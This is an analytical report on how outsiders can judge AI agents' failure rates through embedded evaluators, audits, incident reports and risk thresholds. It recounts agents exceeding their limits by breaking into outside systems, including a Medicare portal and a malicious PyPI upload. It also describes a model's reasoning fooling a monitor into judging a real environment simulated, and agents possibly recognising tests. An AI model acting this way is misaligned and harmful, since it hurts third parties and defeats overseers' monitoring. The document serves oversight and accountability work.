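In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators are to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that an open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet settled what embedded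 evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
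| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |

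These assessments cover evidence that METR's first investigation did not. For example, Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt. The second question is about *d* for the kind of failure an agent is most likely to hide.

Assessors still have much less access than employees do, as thezvi points out. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says more will follow.

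### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if staff feel free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations,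 and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a joint letter in which the three fired researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries OpenAI's full reply. The company said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not specify what the three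 researchers had done.

Outsiders have no evidence that would show whether OpenAI had a good reason that it cannot publish or, as the researchers say, had none. Either way, if employees believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an assessor, they will say less, and the inspector won't be able to tell what they held back. Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

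### When the company picks and pays its inspector

In all these arrangements, the company under inspection decided whom to let in. In comments to CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the concern that an auditor who published an unfavourable report might stop getting work.

The damage to A can be estimated. Suppose A starts out thinking that B's agents are as likely to meet the limit as to miss it. A good auditor passes 90% of systems that meet the limit, but also wrongly passes 20% of those that don't. After a pass, A's confidence should be:

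0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If the auditor fears losing B's business and passes 60% of bad systems, a pass raises A's confidence in the system only to 60%. B can similarly weaken the evidence with honest auditors by hiring three and showing A only the best result. If the auditors err independently, a bad system has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, and A's confidence should be about 67%.

An auditor's fear discredits bad findings less than good ones. If the frightened auditor fails B's agents, A can still be 80% sure that they miss the limit, compared with 89% if the good auditor fails them. METR's account of a mass attack on another company is a bad finding, so METR's dependence on OpenAI's cooperation does little to discredit it. That dependence is more worrying for what the report leaves out.

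Separate funding is the most obvious remedy. METR took no fee from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so donors can evidently pay for some of this work. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and donations may not cover regular audits of every large developer. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted by CNBC, that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate funders from evaluators, but without making taxpayers pay.

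Inspectors who take no money from a company still depend on it to invite them back. METR admitted that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it had considered the risk of discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders, though it stood by its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI controlled the scope, redactions and future access. One wanted the law to require investigations like those the US National Transportation Safety Board conducts after air crashes. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the data proved insufficient.

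Publication rights deal with part of this. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR could state at the top whether these restrictions had removed anything important to its conclusions, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It reported that they had not, except where noted. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

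### What US law asks of auditors

If the law required audits, a developer could no longer choose to go without one. The table lists the main measures as Kalkar and colleagues and CNBC describe them.

| Measure | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have independent, qualified professionals audit them for catastrophic risk every year | From 2028 |
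| California SB 813 | Lets organisations earn official status as independent verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods | By 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state | By 2029 |
| White House accord | Encourages AI companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Presented in September 2026 |

California's laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one, while Illinois requires developers to undergo audits. The accord is a voluntary one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It may have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would go further than Illinois by requiring an assessment every six months by federally licensed verifiers.

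Even the Illinois audits may not answer A's question, because they cover catastrophic risks, not failures such as an agent deleting one customer's files. For ordinary failures like this, A would probably have to make an audit a condition of its contract with B.

### Relying on an audit without seeing the data

Investors rely on a financial auditor's opinion without reading the company's books, and A could use an audit of B in the same way. Brundage and colleagues expect the full report to go to the audited company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. That shorter version has to contain enough information for A to decide for itself.

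The opinion should begin with the claim the auditor tested, as OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* recommends for evaluation reports generally. Brundage and colleagues ask for the scope, the level of assurance, the reasoning and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Kalkar and colleagues add the tools and data that affect performance, the uses the finding excludes and whatever the auditor did not review. A also needs the counts used to calculate a failure rate. The following invented entries show what an opinion on B's agents might contain.

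| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | At most one unauthorised deletion or leak of data per 100,000 runs |
| System | Agent version 4.2, with the safeguards it ships with |
| Conditions of use | Editing code in a customer's repository, with no access to the open internet |
| Recorded failures and exposure | 18 in 3 million runs, March to August |
| Test of the monitoring | Caught 90 of 100 staged failures |
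| Not examined | Training records |
| Redactions | Two, neither of which affects the conclusion |
| Assurance and payment | AAL-2, paid from a pooled fund |
| Valid until | The next change to the model or its safeguards |

A can now estimate the failure rate itself without seeing any transcripts. Allowing for the failures that the monitoring misses, it gets about 0.7 in 100,000 runs. If it uses the pessimistic end of the range for both the failure count and the monitoring, it gets about 1.2 in 100,000. The audit therefore doesn't quite establish B's claim of one in 100,000, but it puts B's agents well within A's own limit of 5 in 100,000.

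The answer holds only for work like that in the audit. If A plans to give the agents access to the open internet, for example, the opinion doesn't cover that, and A would have to commission further auditing or run its own tests.

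## What do shared incident reports reveal?

An audit like this needs B's consent and takes time. Meanwhile, A can read incident reports published by developers, victims and outside researchers. A good report describes the agent's task, what the agent did instead and who was harmed, but it rarely gives the number of other runs that went well.

### From a count of reports to a failure rate

The number of failures B records depends on its failure rate *r*, its number of runs *n* and the share its monitoring catches, *d*. The number it publishes also depends on *q*, the share of recorded failures that it chooses to report:

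published reports = *r* × *n* × *d* × *q*

Suppose one developer publishes six reports in a year and another publishes two. All the figures here are invented.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 6 | 2 |
| Runs | 10 million | 1 million |
| Share of failures noticed | 90% | 20% |
| Share of noticed failures reported | 100% | 50% |
| Implied failures per 100,000 runs | 0.07 | 2 |

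Y's agents fail 30 times as often as X's, although Y published a third as many reports. Anyone who saw only the top row would choose Y. X would also seem to get worse if it improved its monitoring, because it would detect and report more of its failures.

In 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It publishes the reports with a warning that it has not adjusted the counts for the number of cars or the miles they drive. The counts also depend on how companies learn of crashes. Some manufacturers' cars transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only when a customer complains.

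Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can turn its crash reports into rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and reports markedly fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Waymo staff did the study, but others can check its crash counts against NHTSA's. A fair comparison must also allow for human drivers' unreported crashes. NHTSA has estimated that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so a human injury-crash rate based on police records has to be divided by 0.68.

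B could publish the number of runs its agents make, as Waymo publishes its cars' mileage. Until it does, A can use the reports to learn how agents fail, but not how often. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes agents that were told to use only local files but uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it. A can set up the same situation for B's agents and see what they do.

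The dates of reports are also a poor guide to when incidents happened. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often waited to collect several cases into one report. The six incidents OpenAI reported together in September included one from the previous October.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had carried out the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic looked for similar failures of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

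Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm whose test environments were involved, noticed the incidents at the time, and neither did the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach. In one incident, Claude put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

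Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.2. But all three happened because Irregular's environments were connected to the internet when both companies thought they were not. If A treats them as one event that always produces three incidents, the interval widens to about 0.05 to 12.

Even a precise rate would apply only to an unusual kind of work. Anthropic had told Claude to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to mount a cyberattack. If A's work is writing code, the rate from these tests is probably much too high.

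The rate may be far too low for an agent that actually gets online during such an exercise. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, but did not say in how many it did. If Claude got online in only 1,000 runs, the rate among those would be 300 in 100,000.

The search had also missed some transcripts. While gathering material for an investigation by METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A filter for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

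Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, with a solution outside the permitted targets, to see how often its models would use it. The results from its three sources differ greatly.

| Source | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| July search of hacking tests | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 2 in 100,000 |
| Wider search | 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts | Less than 1 in 100 million |
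| Simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action | About 80% |
| Simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Severely harmful action | About 30% |

A would need to know which of these situations its own work resembles before using any of the rates. The count of four is also a minimum. When Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event, the monitor missed the PyPI attack because Claude's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. In the wider search, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and could have been misled in the same way.

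### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

A can estimate how many incidents are missing if it has two lists from different sources. Suppose B logs 12 incidents and victims report 10, with 4 on both lists. Together the lists contain 18 different incidents.

As in the earlier check for omissions, the victims' list gives an estimate of *d*: B logged 4 of the 10 incidents on it, or 40%. If B's 12 logged incidents are 40% of the total, the total is:

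12 × 10 / 4 = 30

About 12 incidents would then be on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. With only four matches, the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for the total number of incidents runs from 19 to about 90.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other. If conspicuous incidents tend to reach both lists, there will be too many matches and the estimate of 30 will be too low.

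The estimate will be too high if the lists overlap less than they would by chance, which could happen if B pays the victims it knows about to keep quiet. Underestimates are probably more common with AI agents, because an agent that hides the evidence of an incident hides it from both the developer and the victim.

A must also leave out of the victims' list any victim who learned of the incident from B. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If A listed all of those organisations, every one would match OpenAI's log, and the log would look complete.

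Once A removes them, it may have no list left. Neither of the victims Anthropic reached would have been on such a list, and with no matches the formula divides by zero. Some incidents have no victim who is paying attention. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, for example, had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A would need more people like the researchers who documented that episode to have a useful second list.

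### When does silence mean bad news?

If B has published no incident reports, A may have reason to assume the worst. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers should do so when a seller keeps quiet, provided the seller can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

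Suppose developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average score, 50. Every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The rest now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain, and customers can infer that a developer that doesn't publish has a very low score.

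The argument fails if disclosure harms the developer. Suppose publishing does as much harm as losing 10 points of its score. Developers that score below 20 then stay silent. Customers expect a silent developer to score 10, so one that scores 20 gains 10 points by publishing, which only offsets the harm. Robert Verrecchia worked out this kind of partial disclosure in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). For B, the harms include exposed trade secrets and lawsuits. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, for example, quotes a count of failures that he says the company had given his office.

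Ronald Dye found another gap in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A seller may have no evidence, and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose publishing is free again, but only three quarters of developers know their scores. If *t* is the score below which informed developers stay silent, customers will expect a silent developer to score:

(¼ × 50 + ¾ × *t*/100 × *t*/2) / (¼ + ¾ × *t*/100)

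A developer whose score is exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so this average must equal *t*, which makes *t* about 33. Half of the silent developers are then hiding a score below 33, and the other half don't know theirs. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they overestimate the scores that developers are hiding.

B can also choose not to learn about its incidents, by keeping few logs or never searching the ones it has. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a disclosure law can encourage this. If the law forces sellers to publish the results of any test they run, customers assume that a silent seller ran no test, and they stop treating silence as a bad sign. Some sellers will then prefer not to test. A law that made developers report every incident they knew of, without making them look for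 incidents, could have the same effect. Anthropic has four break-ins on record because it searched for them, and a developer that never searched would have none to report.

Searching can also be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents.

A can avoid part of this problem by asking B about its search for incidents rather than the incidents themselves. A could ask how many transcripts B examined, from which months, and by what method. B knows whether it looked for incidents even if it doesn't know how many it has had, so it can't claim ignorance. B may still object that the number of transcripts would show a competitor how heavily customers use its agents, but an auditor could confirm the search without giving A the number.

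### Who has to report what

Several reporting schemes now exist, and they differ in who gets to read the reports.

| Scheme | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
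| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | None announced | Member companies |
| OpenAI's own framework | Misaligned behaviour of its models | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |
| NHTSA's crash order | Crashes involving automated vehicles | Days for serious crashes, monthly for many others | NHTSA, which publishes much of the data |

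The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the most detailed rules. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. That report must analyse the cause and include any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. Developers do not have to include the number of runs, so the AI Office may be unable to calculate an incident rate from the reports.

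The AI Office could, however, try capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between separate lists. Signatories must make it easier for users and other third parties to report incidents, either to the signatory or directly to the authorities. The AI Office may therefore have one list from the developer and another from third parties. Providers of high-risk AI systems also have a separate duty to report serious incidents, described in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), and those reports could be a further source.

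Many failures fall outside these rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the EU categories cleanly. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's break-ins probably would not qualify under either provision.

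The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. If A and B were both members, A might learn of B's failures through the agreement, but a customer or a rival state would not.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a report can take. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the break-in from government emails. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

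OpenAI's security team recorded the breach nearly eight weeks after it happened, having found it in a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about four weeks later, on 10 September. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, put the whole delay at 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they found it about 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September.

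OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He accepted that it should have sent a partial warning much sooner, and agreed that without the email the breach might never have become known.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If the EU's five-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report in August instead of September. But the limit runs from the day a developer becomes aware of an incident, so only better monitoring could have shortened the first eight weeks.

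Deadlines also have little effect if organisations miss them. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of the agency's record. Over seven years, Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them at least 50 days after it learned of them.

Victims don't always want publicity either. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI's six reports of 16 September did not mention the breach. The company's framework generally puts cases that affect third parties on its slowest track. Giving the victim time to repair the flaw is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim. So the failures most like the ones A fears may be the last to appear in OpenAI's public reports.

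Early reports can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of the exercise. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The EU allows for such corrections by combining a quick first report with a fuller final one, but A may fix the wrong problem if it reads only the first.

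### Could sharing make AI more dangerous?

Competition law is one obstacle to sharing. In the US, competitors may not agree to restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can help them do so. If A and B exchanged incident reports and then both postponed a release, a court might suspect an agreement. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry, saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Technical details of an attack seldom reveal prices or business plans. Sensitive information is harder to remove from a report about an unreleased model, because the report itself reveals that the model exists. A and B could send such reports to a regulator or another neutral body, which would pass on only the safety lessons.

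Incident reports can also contain details that would help attackers. Developers can reduce this risk by sending the details to the victim first and publishing a shorter account once the problem is fixed. In July Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. Readers must therefore rely on the company's summary of the others, unless an outside organisation such as METR checks it.

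A more surprising objection comes from models of technology races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, using the winning team's *s*. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage over the runner-up, and let *e* measure hostility, from 0 if a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own to 1 if it finds that victory as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses:

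*s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. Two evenly matched teams therefore end up with almost no safety.

In this model, information makes the race more dangerous. When two fully hostile teams have capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader's average advantage is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster falls to one half.

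Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study the same problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that teams take more risks when they learn the race is close, and have less reason to when they learn the gap is wide. The danger from sharing therefore depends on how close A and B are, which they may not know until they have shared.

These models are about capability, whereas A mostly wants to know about failures and safeguards. A can't learn how close B is to its next breakthrough from a report that B's monitoring missed an agent's file uploads. Of the three kinds of information that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers, the models apply most directly to capabilities of concern. Some failure reports also reveal capability, though. For example, a report that an agent found a new way out of a sealed test also shows how skilled the agent is. Such a report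 adds little to what rivals can measure themselves if the AI model is already on sale, but it could add a lot if the model is unreleased.

The models also leave out the possibility that one team's report helps another find a fault of its own, as happened in July. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. OpenAI's report did reveal something about its AI systems' abilities, but one of its closest rivals immediately responded by pausing some of its own work.

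## How many errors are tolerable, and who decides?

Tests, audits and incident reports can help A estimate how often B's agents fail, but A still has to judge whether that rate is low enough. A's limit of 5 failures in 100,000 runs is its tolerable error rate, the highest failure rate it will accept for a given use. Two parties can agree on the estimate and still choose different limits.

### Weighing harm against benefit

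The simplest rule is to accept a system when its expected harm is smaller than its expected benefit. If *p* is the failure rate per run, *L* the loss from one failure and *b* the benefit of one run, A should accept when:

*p* × *L* < *b*

The limit on *p* is therefore *b*/*L*. Suppose each run of B's agents saves A $10 of staff time, and one unauthorised deletion costs A $200,000. A's limit is then 10/200,000, or 5 in 100,000.

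Now suppose that each deletion also costs A's customers $800,000, and that everyone agrees B's agents fail twice in 100,000 runs. The next table shows what each side gains or loses per run.

| | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $4 | Gains $6 |
| A's customers | $0 | $16 | Lose $16 |
| Both together | $10 | $20 | Lose $10 |

A would use the agents, but its customers would not want it to. More data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because nobody disputes the failure rate. If A had to compensate its customers in full, the highest failure rate it would accept would fall to 1 in 100,000, and it would reject the agents.

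Compensation works less well when the harm is larger than A could pay for, or when people die. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators should ideally set the limits for AI's risks to public safety. Companies have weaker incentives to choose a limit that suits society, since much of the harm would fall on other people.

The simple rule also treats one accident that kills 1,000 people like 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators are stricter about the single large accident. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is 10^−5/*N*^2. An accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly chance of up to 1 in 100,000, but one that kills 1,000 must be 10,000 times rarer, at most 1 in a billion. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance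 criteria in Denmark and the EU* proposes limits that tighten at a similar rate, from about 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents with up to one death to about 1 in 100,000 for those with up to ten.

### Standards in established industries

Many industries set a fixed limit on failures. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that this is about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

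The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two limits for risk. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and those below the lower limit are broadly acceptable. Between them, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For a member of the public near a UK nuclear plant, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the lower limit is 1 in a million. HSE extended this approach beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

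HSE's upper limit for workers is looser, at 1 in 1,000 a year. According to radiation safety guidance from the University of Glasgow, a Royal Society study group had concluded in 1983 that a risk of this size at work might be acceptable. One justification for the difference is that workers are paid, whereas the plant's neighbours may get little in return for the risk.

Under ALARP, an operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose B could cut its failure rate from 2 to 1 in 100,000 runs by having a second model check every deletion. If each failure costs $1 million, the check prevents $10 of expected harm per run. If the check cost $15 per run, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it, because $15 isn't grossly more than $10. If it cost $200 per run, B could probably leave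 it out. The boundary is vague, and HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means. Koessler and colleagues report further criticism that ALARP encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

European railway engineers have another method, minimum endogenous mortality, which the standard EN 50126 describes. It starts with the age group that has the lowest death rate, children aged 5 to 15. Technology, such as transport and machinery, kills about 2 in 10,000 of them a year. The method assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, so a new system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

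Transport regulators also use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must carry no more overall risk than the best existing ones. If A took its own agents as the reference, its limit would be their estimated rate of 2 in 100,000, not 5. Because the rule compares overall risk, a system can be worse in one respect if it is better in another, so B's agents could leak data slightly more often if they deleted less. A rival's model could also be the reference, but this creates other problems.

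Human performance can also help set a tolerable error rate. Road deaths per mile give self-driving cars a fairly clear benchmark, but few companies have such a figure for office work. Even when they do, comparing only the rates can hide a rise in total errors. Suppose A finds that its engineers wrongly delete data in 5 of every 100,000 tasks. B's agents, at 2 in 100,000, look safer. But if the engineers do 100,000 tasks a year and the agents would do 10 million, wrongful deletions would rise from 5 a year to 200.

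Each standard requires A to know something different about B's agents.

| Standard | What A must know |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The agents' failure rate, and how much harm each failure does |
| ALARP | The same, plus which safeguards B could still add and what they would cost |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | How many people the agents could kill, and each person's yearly chance of death |
| GAMAB | How the agents compare with an existing system across all types of failure |
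| Human performance | How often people fail at the same work, including failures they don't report |

ALARP is the hardest for an outsider to apply, because B knows far more than A about the safeguards B could add. Minimum endogenous mortality suits trains better than coding agents, whose failures mostly cost money. GAMAB may be the easiest to apply, because A can run both companies' agents on the same tests and compare them without knowing either agent's exact failure rate in use.

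Most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. AI regulators could do the same, but they would have to choose whom to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance that existing regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Once A has a limit, it needs a test to decide whether B's agents meet it. It can make two mistakes, which are to accept agents that are too dangerous or to reject agents that are safe enough. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, A could require 3,000 runs without a failure. A system exactly at the limit would pass about 5% of the time:

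0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

But a system ten times safer, with 1 failure in 10,000 runs, would pass only 74% of the time (0.9999^3,000). A would reject the other 26% of such systems because of one or two failures. A can reject fewer of them, without passing more unsafe systems, by running a longer test and allowing some failures.

| Test | Passes a system at the limit | Rejects a system twice as safe | Rejects a system ten times safer |
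|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 runs | 5% | 78% | 26% |
| At most one in 4,750 runs | 5% | 69% | 8% |
| At most two in 6,300 runs | 5% | 61% | 3% |

Each of the three tests will often fail a system that is only twice as safe as it needs to be. B therefore has a reason to aim for an error rate well below the limit, and A shouldn't treat a failed test as proof that the system is dangerous. At A's actual limit of 5 in 100,000, each test would need 20 times as many runs.

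A must set the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. Otherwise it might plan for 3,000 runs, see one failure, and then extend the test to 4,750 in the hope of seeing no more. A system at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time under this approach, instead of 5%. That chance grows if B can ask for another extension after each failure.

The two mistakes hurt different people. If A wrongly accepts B's agents, A's customers may lose their data. If A wrongly rejects them, B loses a sale and A loses the savings. It would be fair to let the people at risk, or a regulator acting for them, set the rate of wrong acceptances, and to let B decide how many extra runs to pay for to reduce wrong rejections. B would gain from a longer test only if its agents were safer than the limit, because the longer tests in the table are no easier to pass for agents at or above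 it.

The chance of accepting an unsafe system should be lower when the harm is irreversible. To cut it from 5% to 1% with a test that allows no failures, A would need about 4,600 runs, and it would then reject 37% of systems ten times safer than the limit. Whether that is tolerable depends on what people lose when a good system isn't used. The loss may be small for a coding agent, but wrongly rejecting a system that diagnoses disease could also lead to deaths.

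These percentages account only for chance, so A needs an extra margin of safety in case B's agents recognise some of the tests. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

### When every developer meets its limit

A limit that looks strict for one developer may be loose for a whole industry. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a severe event in a given year, and the events are independent. The chance of at least one is:

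1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

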